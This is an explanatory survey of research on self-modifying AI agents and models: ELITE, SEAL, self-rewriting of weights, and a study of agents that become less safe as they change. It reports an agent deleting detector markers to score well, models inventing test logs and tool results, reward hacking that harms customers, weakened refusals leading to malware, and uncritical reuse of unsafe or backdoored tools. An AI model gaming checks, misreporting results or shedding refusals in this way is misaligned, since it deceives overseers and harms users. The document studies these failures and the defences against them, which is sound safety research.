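In the DGM, agent 114 got a perfect score by removing the markers that a detector relied on. Fu and colleagues found that a model in their search occasionally proposed loosening the test conditions, for example with longer time limits or more retries. They blocked such edits by restricting which files the agents could change. Edits like these raise the score, so a search that selects by score would favour any that got through. ELITE would give them no advantage, so ten generations of selection would not make them more common.

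A model might still write such an edit once, because training often rewards models for passing tests. ELITE would then have to catch the edit with its list of permitted files or by reading the code.

ELITE still selects edits, but the ones most likely to survive are those that look complete, useful and compatible to the model that integrates them. If that model rates tidy code with confident comments more highly, the process will favour such code whether or not it works. Agent 114's harmless-sounding comment might have persuaded the model too. In ELITE the same model proposes, writes and judges the changes, so it may miss the same mistake at all three steps.

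How much this matters depends on how well models can judge an agent from its code. Fu and colleagues had a model compare pairs of agents without seeing any test results, then ranked the agents by its preferences. The rank correlation with the agents' Polyglot scores was 0.68 when the model read each agent's complete files, but 0.40 when it read the original code and a list of changes.

On Terminal-Bench, the agent the judge chose solved an average of 32.7 of the 89 tasks, while the agent with the best score during the search averaged 25. The judge had detected from the code that the second agent's main new feature, a step for checking its own answers, was switched off by default. In this case, reading the code predicted performance better than a noisy score did. But the judge was a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, an advantage that ELITE doesn't have.

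Wang, Zhu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had three models revise a scaffold over several rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, guided only by the models' own assessment of their earlier attempts. The average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. The average rose to 72.3% when the models kept the original scaffold, made five attempts at each task and picked the best. This method of revising scaffolds differs from ELITE's because the models reviewed records of past attempts and did not compare separate implementations of different ideas. But Ren and colleagues did not compare ELITE with repeated attempts, so we don't know whether its scaffolds would beat that simpler use of computation.

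A model's judgment of edits can also improve if it is given their results. Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, added a forecaster to the hyperagents system. It predicts how a proposed edit will affect each task. If it predicts poor results, the meta agent can revise the edit once before the test. Every five generations, the meta agent rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions based on its past errors. The new version replaces the old one only if it better predicts the effects of later edits.

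On 166 Polyglot exercises not used in the search, the agents from this system gained a median of 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 for ordinary hyperagents. The forecaster's error fell by 9% to 24% during the search. ELITE has no comparable way to learn from its errors. In the run the paper describes in detail, two of the five accepted updates lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, and ELITE continued from both with no signal that the score had fallen.

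## SEAL and self-rewriting, where the model changes its own weights

Nearly all the systems so far, from STOP to ELITE, change the scaffold and leave the model's weights alone. Whatever such a system learns has to be given to the model again each time, through its prompt or tools. A change to the weights stays in the model and takes up no room in the prompt. Researchers have tried two ways for a model to change its own weights. It can write its own training material, or it can write code that sets the weights directly.

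### Self-edits

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that changes a model's weights through training. The model writes a self-edit, which consists of training data and sometimes training settings. SEAL then applies the self-edit through ordinary fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model.

Suppose the bookkeeping pipeline's model receives a memo announcing that, from May, invoices from Harlow Paper are due in 45 days instead of 30. Its self-edit might include these lines:

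- An invoice that Harlow Paper sends on 1 June is due by 16 July.
- Harlow Paper gave its customers less time to pay in April than in May.

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the model more likely to produce these sentences. The model should then be able to answer questions about the new terms without seeing the memo. Zweiger and colleagues compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

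### The inner update and the outer loop

SEAL has one loop inside another. The inner loop applies a self-edit. Given a context C, such as the memo, the model writes a self-edit SE, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the weights θ into new weights:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

To save computation, the fine-tuning uses a common method called LoRA. For each large weight matrix W, it trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W instead of adjusting every number in W directly. Together, B and A have far fewer numbers than W.

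The outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. It tests the updated model on a task τ, in this case a set of questions about the memo, and gives a reward:

r(SE, τ, θ) = 1 if θ′ does better on τ than θ, and 0 otherwise

The goal is to raise the average reward over many contexts and self-edits:

J(θ) = E[r(SE, τ, θ)]

Zweiger and colleagues first tried two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but training was unstable. They settled on a simpler method, in which the model writes several self-edits for each context, the system tries them all, and fine-tuning teaches the model to write more like the successful ones:

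θₜ₊₁ = SFT(θₜ, self-edits that earned a reward)

Each round needs fresh self-edits, because one that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one.

During this training, θ′ is a test copy that SEAL discards after scoring. Only the outer update lasts, so the model gets better at writing self-edits without keeping the facts in them. To make it remember the memo, someone would have to run the inner update again and keep the result.

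SEAL's rewards take a lot of compute because scoring one self-edit means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three trials of each self-edit. These 750 small training runs took about six hours on two H100 processors.

### Learning facts from a passage

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and SQuAD, a set of short passages with questions about them. The model had to answer 974 questions without seeing the passages. In one version, it learned a single passage at a time, starting afresh each time. In the other, it learned 200 passages in one training run.

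| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's notes | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's notes, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the bare passage hardly helped, so the model needed the facts reworded. After two rounds, its own notes helped it about as much as notes written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Its own notes led by 0.7 points on single passages, or about seven questions. Further rounds added little.

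All these notes came from a prompt that asked for a list of implications of the passage. When Zweiger and colleagues asked for a *long* list instead, the untrained model reached 49.3%, more than SEAL's 47.0% after training. Asking it to rewrite the passage in several ways gave 49.4%. So the outer loop probably worked partly by teaching the model to write more, which a one-word change to the prompt could also achieve. But training still helped with the better prompts. Two rounds raised the score with the rewriting prompt to 55.6%, and the gains across all five prompts ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 points.

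### Choosing settings for grid puzzles

The other experiment used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Here the model, Llama-3.2-1B, made its self-edit by choosing from a menu of training options instead of writing sentences. It chose which altered copies of the examples to train on (such as rotated or flipped grids), how fast to learn, and how many times to go through the data.

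After outer-loop training on 11 puzzles, the model wrote five self-edits for each of eight new ones. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5%) led to a correct solution. The success rate was 20% before the outer-loop training and 0% without any fine-tuning.

These figures are weak evidence of performance on ARC as a whole. The researchers had picked puzzles that this small model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all eight with one fixed configuration designed by people. The model only had to find one good configuration and keep choosing it, which it did about three-quarters of the time.

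### Forgetting, and templates the model wrote itself

A model that is meant to keep learning has to apply one self-edit after another. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a stream of passages, updating the weights after each one and retesting the model on all the earlier ones. Its scores on the earlier passages fell gradually, though the model never collapsed. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting. SEAL's reward doesn't discourage it, because the reward covers only the newest passage. Zweiger told MIT News, in *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, that "fully deployed self-adapting models are still far off".

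SEAL's model fills in a template that people wrote, such as the request for implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) had a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also write the templates and the training settings. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the best and worst templates so far.

Without the archive, accuracy on new passages stayed between 26% and 29%. Many of the model's templates were instructions to write metaphors and paradoxes, which are a poor way to memorise facts. With the archive, accuracy began at 4.4% because the model had chosen a learning rate that badly damaged its weights. Later templates avoided similar failures recorded in the archive, and accuracy peaked at 45.1% after two rounds. The human-written rewriting template scored 50.3% without any training of the model.

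The model also stopped exploring. By the last round, its five templates were nearly identical, with a similarity score of 0.98 out of 1. None of its templates displaced the two best human-written templates that the researchers had put in the archive at the start, so the model kept getting the same examples and copying them.

Four rounds of training lowered the rewriting template's score from 50.3% to 40.7% in this study, whereas training had helped in the SEAL experiments. Cheong and colleagues changed several things at once, including the model, and left the original passage out of the training data. They suspect that the rewrites grew shorter and dropped facts. The outer loop's benefit seems to depend on details of the set-up.

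### Rewriting weights without training

In SEAL, the model chooses what to learn, and a fine-tuning algorithm computes the change to each weight. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, removed the algorithm. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a Python session in which it could load and replace its own weight matrices. The session blocks optimizers and the gradients they use to calculate which way to move each weight. The researchers call this self-rewriting.

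At each turn, the model can either run code on the weights, have the edited or unedited model answer practice problems, or collect hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Every layer adds to this list through two output matrices. The model can run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The edit affects only the test runs, and the copy that does the reasoning keeps its original weights.

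Before one session, the model answered 256 maths problems, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer. It got only 18.8% right, but 80.5% of its answers hit that limit before finishing, and nearly all the finished ones were correct. The model concluded from these figures that its reasoning was sound but too long.

The model then compared its hidden states on answers that finished and answers that did not. The states differed most in the late layers, so it edited layer 56 and later layer 48. In tests, these edits mostly made things worse. After several failures, the model suggested that the long-windedness might start in an earlier layer and moved to layer 8. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers, took the direction from one average to the other, and weakened that direction by 5% in the layer's two output matrices. This edit did better in three tests in a row,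 and the model submitted it.

### Weakening one direction

The edit used a helper function that the researchers had supplied. It replaces a matrix W with

W − αuuᵀW

where u is a direction, written as a list of numbers with length 1, and α is the share of it to remove. Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 0.05. The formula then changes this small matrix as follows:

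```
W = [ 10   0 ]      new W = [ 9.7  -0.12 ]
    [  5   5 ]              [ 4.6   4.84 ]
```

For the input (1, 0), the old matrix gives the output (10, 5), whose component along u is 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10. The new matrix gives (9.7, 4.6), whose component along u is 0.6 × 9.7 + 0.8 × 4.6 = 9.5, or 5% less. Both outputs have a component of −5 in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to u. The edit therefore reduces only the component along u, even though it changes all four numbers in the matrix.

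Because u is the difference between two averages, it picks up anything that separates the two groups of answers. Unfinished answers probably belong to harder problems, for instance, so u may capture difficulty as well as "this answer will not finish". If it captured only the latter, weakening it would make the model slightly more inclined to stop.

### The paired test and the eight checked sessions

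The model judges its edits with a paired test, in which the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For each problem i, the test computes

dᵢ = share of correct answers with the edit − share without it

and averages dᵢ over the problems. If the unedited model gets one of three answers right and the edited one gets two, dᵢ is 1/3. Using the same problems on both sides means that an easy batch can't flatter the edit.

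The session described above raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems only from 57.2% to 58.3%, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then reserved 300 practice problems that the model could not see. The surrounding software tested the finished edit once on 256 of them, and the model received the result and had to either submit the edit or withdraw it.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions under this rule. Three of those five had produced no edit worth keeping, and in the other two the check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. The table shows the three edits the model submitted, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

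| Version | Gain in the check | Correct on 490 unseen problems | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86.1% |
| Session 1 | 2.5 points | 57.8% | – | – |
| Session 2 | 6.6 points | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 | 2.5 points | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86.3% |

The best edit, from session 8, raised the score by 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 8.1) without using the helper function. Forty-eight of the model's 64 layers carry a running summary of the text so far, which fades as new tokens arrive. The edit added 0.5 to a setting in all 48. According to the model's explanation, this makes the summary fade faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often. The edit from session 2 subtracted five times one direction in the last layer, which reversed the direction and made it four times as strong (1 − 5 = −4).

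The check ranked edits poorly. It gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, although session 1's edit gained almost nothing on unseen problems and session 8's gained the most. The check's 4,096-token limit may be part of the reason.

### Where the 6.6 points came from

The edited model finished more of its answers, and the finished ones were right about as often as before (last column of the table). If accuracy among finished answers had stayed at exactly 86.1%, the extra finished answers would have raised the score by about 6.5 points, so practically all of the gain comes from answers that no longer run out of tokens.

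Most of those answers were not stuck in a loop. The paper's opening example is a problem on which the unedited model repeated one sentence 549 times, but only 5.6% of its answers to the 490 problems ended in such repetition. The session 8 edit cut the share of answers that reached the token limit by 7.5 points, so even if it had ended every loop, the rest of that reduction must have come from answers that were still making some progress. A higher token limit might have let some of these finish without any edit. Finishing sooner is useful because it saves computation on every answer, but it is different from being able to solve problems that were previously too hard.

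An earlier experiment suggests the same conclusion. Takehi and colleagues had a frontier model edit the weights of a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the smaller model's score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to *Edits Without Abilities* (2026), 93% of the small model's original answers had looped until they hit the token limit. Edits barely helped another small model that rarely looped. Takehi and colleagues concluded that editing weights could remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already had, but could not add one it lacked.

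Fan and colleagues write that over the eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises". It did rise, but the phrase misleadingly suggests that each session built on the last. Every session starts from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaces the previous one instead of adding to it. The sessions differ only in their random seed, so they amount to eight separate attempts at one task. Three different results in random order have a one-in-six chance of rising. The check also compares each new edit with the original model, not with the edit currently in use, so a weaker edit in a ninth session could have replaced the best one.

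The model also had more guidance than the phrase "by its own reasoning" suggests. Its instructions were to study its unfinished answers, find the parts of the network responsible and try to reduce the number of such answers. The researchers supplied both the function for weakening a direction and one that computes the direction between two group averages. The layer 8 edit combines the two. The model's own contribution was to choose the answers, the layer and the strength, and to abandon edits that failed.

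### Smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models of the same family. The smallest, with 2 billion weights (2B), made no edits. Nine in ten of its code runs failed, and it wrote that it was a text model with no weights it could change. The 4B model added random noise and other guessed changes to as many as 240 weight matrices and vectors. The edited version solved nothing in any of its 17 paired tests, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests couldn't reveal any harm. It submitted an edit that cut its accuracy on unseen problems from 47.5% to zero.

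The researchers conclude that self-rewriting emerges with scale. The difference in behaviour is striking, but the evidence comes from one model family and a single complete session for each smaller model. The 27B model also withdrew its edit when it had the same token limit as the others. It succeeded only in later sessions with a lower limit, and the smaller models were not given such sessions. The smaller models had enough chances to test, though, since the 4B and 9B models each ran more paired tests than the 27B model did in its first session.

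### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit may fail because the model edited badly or because no edit could have helped. To tell these apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault that an edit could certainly fix. In a copy of the 27B model, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as spread out as the matrix's normal weights. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. They gave the undamaged model access to the copy and told it only that some of the copy's values were corrupted.

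The model's first edits, to the earliest layers, failed. It then divided the largest weight in each output matrix by the typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model wrote a rule that capped extreme weights at 15 times the typical size, and applied it to the damaged matrix and 19 others that it had wrongly flagged.

| Version | 200 maths problems | 600 image problems |
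|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% | 84.3% |
| Damaged | 0.0% | 7.3% |
| Repaired by the model | 33.0% | 70.2% |

When the researchers applied the cap to the damaged matrix alone, the maths score rose to 55.0%, so the changes to the other 19 matrices had lowered it by 22 points. The repaired rows do not resemble the originals. They are still random, but about 20 times smaller than the noise, which is apparently small enough for the rest of the network to function.

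The model tested its repair only on text, but the repair also helped with images because both kinds of problem pass through the same matrix. On one benchmark, which requires the model to click the right item on a screen, the damaged copy never succeeded, the repaired copy scored 89 out of 100, and the undamaged model scored 93.

The fault was easier to find than this may sound. Fan and colleagues first tried weaker noise, at 20 and 60 times the normal spread, and the model worked almost as well as before. The only damage that broke it was large enough to stand out in a list of maximum values, and an engineer would have found it with a short script. The smaller models still failed. The 9B model's code printed a figure for the damaged matrix about eight times as high as any other, but the model's response didn't mention it.

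An intact model worked out the repair, so this was also not quite self-repair. If an intact copy were available after a real fault, one could restore the original weights, but here the model never saw them. The Python session in these early experiments did not block access to other files, so the researchers checked all 573 code runs and found that none had opened a file containing weights or test problems.

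### Edits that accumulate

In the same month, *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) described a similar system, SelfWrite, in which later edits do build on earlier ones. In each generation, eight separate sessions of Qwen3.8-27B each write a program that edits the model's weights, again without gradients. The system tests all eight edits on 500 hidden maths problems and merges the best one into the model if it shows any gain. The merged model then writes the next eight.

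Accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45% over five generations, with successive gains of 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 points. These figures overstate the benefit of the edits, because the system chose each one for its score on those same problems. On another 500 problems that were not used to choose the edits, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, or 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

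That may be partly luck. Zhang and Li give no confidence interval for this gain. The self-rewriting experiment used about as many problems and twice as many answers to each, and its interval for the session 1 edit extended about 1.4 points either way. The experiment shows that a model can keep working, and perhaps improve slightly, after several merged edits to its weights. But without a comparison run in which the original model wrote every edit, we can't tell whether the edited model became a better editor.

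### Reviewing a change to weights

Fan and colleagues write that a self-written edit can be "read, compared and taken back" like a saved change to code. Taking it back is easy because the original weights are still on disk. Reading it is harder, because a reader can tell from "Add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers" exactly how the numbers change, but not how the model's behaviour will change.

The lines that agent 114 deleted in the Darwin Gödel Machine only printed the markers, so a reader could work out what would happen without them. With weights, a reviewer can't point to the rows that an edit should have left alone, because the same matrices usually contribute to maths, to images and to how the model responds to an angry customer. Even in the two-dimensional example, an edit to one direction changed every number.

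A person can read a SEAL self-edit and catch a false sentence, but can't tell from the text which older facts the model will forget when fine-tuning changes its weights.

Models cannot yet review weights reliably either. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes experiments by Takehi and colleagues in which a frontier model could read a small network's weights and name the game it played. The model could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), but it could when it also saw their attention patterns. According to the paper, an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search rather than understanding. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for weight editing, found that models still lack the precision to patch weights without unintended damage.

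A partial remedy is to check the weight change itself for known warning signs. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes training one copy of a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and another to show its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gives a direction in the weights associated with that trait. A reviewer could measure how far a new edit moves the model along this direction, without finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. The evidence is preliminary, and the method can only find traits that someone thought to look for.

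For now, the main way to review a weight edit is to run the edited model, and the result depends on which questions it is given. The paired test uses maths problems with checkable answers, so it can detect a loss of accuracy on such problems or a rise in unfinished answers. The check on reserved problems helps detect an edit that works only on the problems used to find it. The paired test doesn't cover the model's honesty, its knowledge of other subjects or its refusal of harmful requests, which can weaken when a model trains on its own output. The session 8 edit changed three-quarters of the model's layers and could have altered any of these despite its 6.6-point gain. Fan and colleagues recommend testing every self-edited model for safety as well as for the task, and having a person approve it before use.

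## Agents that became less safe as they changed themselves

Papers on self-modifying agents usually report whether the agent got better at its task. Researchers have mostly found safety problems by chance, as when some of STOP's improvers stopped using a sandbox. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such problems deliberately in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They tested how safely agents behaved after improving themselves with methods that other teams had developed, and where possible they also tested the agents before the change.

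A September 2025 study uses the word "misevolution" for self-modification that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. Its experiments cover changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the control code that arranges calls to the model). The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind those of late 2026.

### Self-training on harmless exercises

In a method called Absolute-Zero, a single model makes up short programming puzzles and then solves them. Python checks the answers, and reinforcement learning updates the model's weights, rewarding correct solutions and puzzles of a useful difficulty. The model needs no outside training data.

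Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the Qwen2.5 models they were built from. They tested the models on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, where the score is the share of answers that a classifier judges safe. They also tested the two models specialised in programming on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious software. The last column of the table gives the models' results on a mathematics test.

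| Model | Safe answers on HarmBench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | Correct on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 64.0% → 59.5% | – | 64.8% → 74.4% |
| 14B base | 64.8% → 57.0% | – | 66.2% → 76.2% |
| 7B coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% | 54.0% → 72.6% |
| 14B coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% | 54.8% → 78.6% |

The models were not very safe to begin with, and on HarmBench they lost only a few points each. The drop on RedCode-Gen was much larger: the 7B coder refused 50 of the 160 requests for malware before the training and only one afterward. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on the 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps.

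The puzzles themselves contained nothing harmful. To test whether reinforcement learning caused the damage, the researchers trained the original 7B coder to imitate the correct solutions from one run. Its HarmBench score fell to 52.25%, lower than after reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that pressure to do well at the task weakens a model's tendency to refuse. The experiment shows that the damage doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, but both versions trained on the same kind of material, so it can't show whether the pressure or the narrowness of the exercises caused it. Programming puzzles never call for a refusal, so nothing in the training corrects a model that starts to refuse less. SEAL's model forgot earlier passages for a similar reason.

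SEAgent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. It trains itself on practice tasks of increasing difficulty generated by a second model, and the training concentrates on the steps where it went wrong. Its success rate on tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%. In 140 test cases involving risky instructions or websites, the rate at which it completed something unsafe also rose, from 39.5% to 55.3%. For phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, that rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

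An agent that gets better at using a computer completes more tasks of every kind, including unsafe ones, so these figures partly measure competence. But the agent also tried to do unsafe things more often in most categories. One user wanted to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle people on social media. According to Shao and colleagues, the original agent explicitly refused harmful instructions, but after training it opened the editing program and began typing the caption.

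### Lessons stored as notes

A model can also become less cautious while its weights stay the same. SE-Agent (a different system, despite the name) writes notes on what worked and reads them during later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-Coder-480B for three rounds on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and its score rose from 46% to 60%.

They then put the accumulated notes into the model's prompt and gave it the 160 malware requests. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced successful malware rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced successful malware.

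Notes about fixing bugs in open-source projects contain no instructions to write malware. Shao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to agents relying too heavily on past experience without checking whether it fits the present case. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) gives a more precise explanation, based on cases in which a stored experience turned a safe response into an unsafe one. It found that harmless experiences could do this because they are all about taking action. Instructions for lighting something, for instance, are fine in most households but dangerous in a few situations. A record of successful jobs contains many examples of an agent carrying out a task and probably none of an agent declining one.

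The content of the notes may not explain the whole drop from 99.4%, because the second prompt was also much longer and encouraged the model to use strategies from earlier successes.

### Refunds and a gunshot wound

An agent that serves customers can learn from their ratings. To see what it would learn, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model saw three successful and three unsuccessful past interactions, along with how often each possible action had led to success. In the customer service cases, success meant a satisfaction score of at least 90.

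When one customer asked, "What is your exchange policy?", the agent issued a refund because refunds had earned higher scores than explanations. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Shao and colleagues call this deployment-time reward hacking, since the agent pursues high ratings even when doing so harms the customer or company the ratings were meant to help.

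They report that leading models made such choices in more than 60% of cases. That figure is an average over very different models, as the results of one of their three runs show. Each number is out of ten.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medicine | Finance | Total of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 24 |
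| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 10 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 39 |

Models were most careful in finance, perhaps because the requests there were more obviously wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to say when to steal from a grandmother's retirement account to buy a cryptocurrency, noting that the profitable investments in its memory had all been legal. It also told the gunshot victim to call an ambulance, even though the records showed that sending people to hospital had received poor ratings.

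No model made an unsafe choice without the memory, so the stored history caused the problem. But the researchers wrote that history and built the conflict into it. The experiment measures how models respond to a misleading record, and provides little evidence of how often a real agent would collect one.

A second experiment let the record build up by itself. Qwen2.5-72B handled simulated customers for 100 rounds, and every ten rounds the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was steady until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, shortly before this it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. Ten requests are a small test, and simulated customers can be worse judges than real ones. One prompt printed in the paper tells a simulated drone shopper to give a high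 score only if the agent lies about the product.

Stored experience may also make models more willing to invent results. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required a tool, but broke the tool so that the tasks were impossible. Qwen3-Coder made up a result in 73.3% of cases when it had about 1,300 stored plans from other tasks, and in 63.3% without them. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 70.0% and 60.0%. Each increase is only three tasks, so this is weak evidence that the stored plans had an effect. The Darwin Gödel Machine's model invented test logs without any such memory.

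### Homemade tools and downloaded ones

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after every job. Shao and colleagues tested what can happen when an agent keeps them. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file, and could write and save a tool for this. Later it had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file with a path such as `../etc/passwd`. A tool that doesn't check the path writes the file outside the intended folder and may overwrite one that the operating system needs.

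Gemini 2.5 Pro read the logs and judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely. Across the eight models, agents handled it unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, to 76% with GPT-4o. The paper's introduction gives the rate as over 76%, but that is GPT-4o's result, not the average. Human reviewers checked the verdicts on two models other than Gemini and mostly agreed with them.

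With GPT-4o, the saved tool was faulty in 48% of cases. In another 28%, the tool was sound, but the agent skipped a check that the new situation required. In a separate example, with no trap in the input, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records and then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postal codes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

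These figures lack a baseline because the experiment didn't require any agent to write new code for the second task. Language models often write insecure code even when they aren't reusing tools, so we can't tell how much of the 65.5% comes from reuse.

Agents can also get tools from the internet. For this test the researchers took eight popular projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a model hide malicious code in them, which produced 371 infected copies. They then asked six models to package these copies as tools. Qwen3-235B did best but rejected only 27 of the 371, or 7.3%. GPT-4o rejected one.

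The prompt made the malicious code unnecessarily hard to detect. It instructed the models to rely mainly on the project's readme file, which describes what the software does, and to use the code only for reference. Programmers with the same instructions might also miss a well-hidden backdoor. Still, the test shows that a model packaging software for its own use won't look for malicious code by default.

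### Three attempts instead of one

A workflow can be as simple as one call to a model that answers the question. AFlow searches for better workflows by changing the current one, testing it on programming exercises and building on the changes that help. Shao and colleagues ran it for 20 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B. In the best workflow, the model made three separate attempts at each exercise and then chose among them. Accuracy on validation exercises rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

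On the malware requests, refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. Nothing in the new workflow looked wrong, but Shao and colleagues found that the selection step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which for these requests was often the more harmful one. In one case it chose a program that connected to the attacker's server over one that only printed a message.

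Choosing from three attempts may explain much of the drop. If the selection step picks working code whenever at least one attempt contains some, the agent refuses only when all three attempts are refusals. With a 36.3% chance of refusal on each attempt, this would happen in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases if the attempts were independent, which is close to the measured 5.6%. They aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the match is partly luck. But any agent that tries several times and keeps the most complete answer has this weakness.

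Shao and colleagues also tried stored memory with the same model. Refusals fell by 34 points with memory and 31 with the new workflow, while successful attacks rose by 22 points with memory and 29 with the new workflow. They concluded that changes to the workflow did more harm, which is true for successful attacks but not for refusals.

### Harm with and without an attacker

The term "misevolution" covers several different dangers that call for different defences. The infected GitHub projects are an ordinary attack, in which an outsider plants the code and the agent brings it in and keeps it while collecting tools. Scanning downloads or restricting their sources would help.

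The archive tool falls in between, because the agent creates the weakness on its own but an attacker has to find it. The malware requests need a malicious user, but that user doesn't have to tamper with the agent or trick it, because the agent's practice on harmless work has already weakened its refusals. A filter on incoming data would have nothing to remove, because the programming puzzles and bug-fix notes are genuine.

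The refund, gunshot wound and medical records cases involve no attacker. The agent does harm by following a rating or reusing a tool in the course of its job. To catch this, someone has to test the agent again after it has changed, on cases where the habit it learned is wrong.

### How much safety the remedies restored

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each kind of change. They trained the self-trained model further on 1,000 pairs of answers, to make it prefer the safe answer in each pair. The other remedies were sentences in a prompt. They told the agent with stored memories that the memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide independently. They told the model that chose among three attempts to avoid unsafe ones, and the model that packaged GitHub projects to assess the projects' safety first.

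| What changed | Measure | Before the change | After it | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (7B base) | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Notes on past tasks | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Record of ratings | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals on RedCode-Gen | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Downloaded tools (Qwen3-235B) | Infected projects rejected | – | 7.3% | 69.0% |

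None of the agents regained all the safety it had lost. The extra training recovered almost three-quarters of the loss, but that loss was small, and the training needed outside data and human supervision, which a self-improving system is supposed not to need. The prompts for the notes, the ratings and the workflow each recovered only about a quarter of the loss. The notes prompt did not reduce performance, and the agent still solved 60% of the programming problems.

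The warning about downloaded code had by far the largest effect. Evidently Qwen3-235B could recognise much of the malicious code but didn't check for it until warned. Weaker models improved less. It would be useful to know how many clean projects a warned model rejects, because an agent that rejects every project would score 100% on this test.

Shao and colleagues point out another limitation of the workflow remedy. They could add a warning to the selection step because they had already traced the harm to it, but an agent that keeps redesigning its workflow may later develop a different weak point. For tools that an agent makes itself, they recommend scanning each new one for known faults and having a model review it again whenever the agent reuses it in a new setting, but they didn't test this. They also recommend running a fixed set of safety tests on every modified version before it goes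 into use, and keeping earlier versions to fall back on.

### Later evidence

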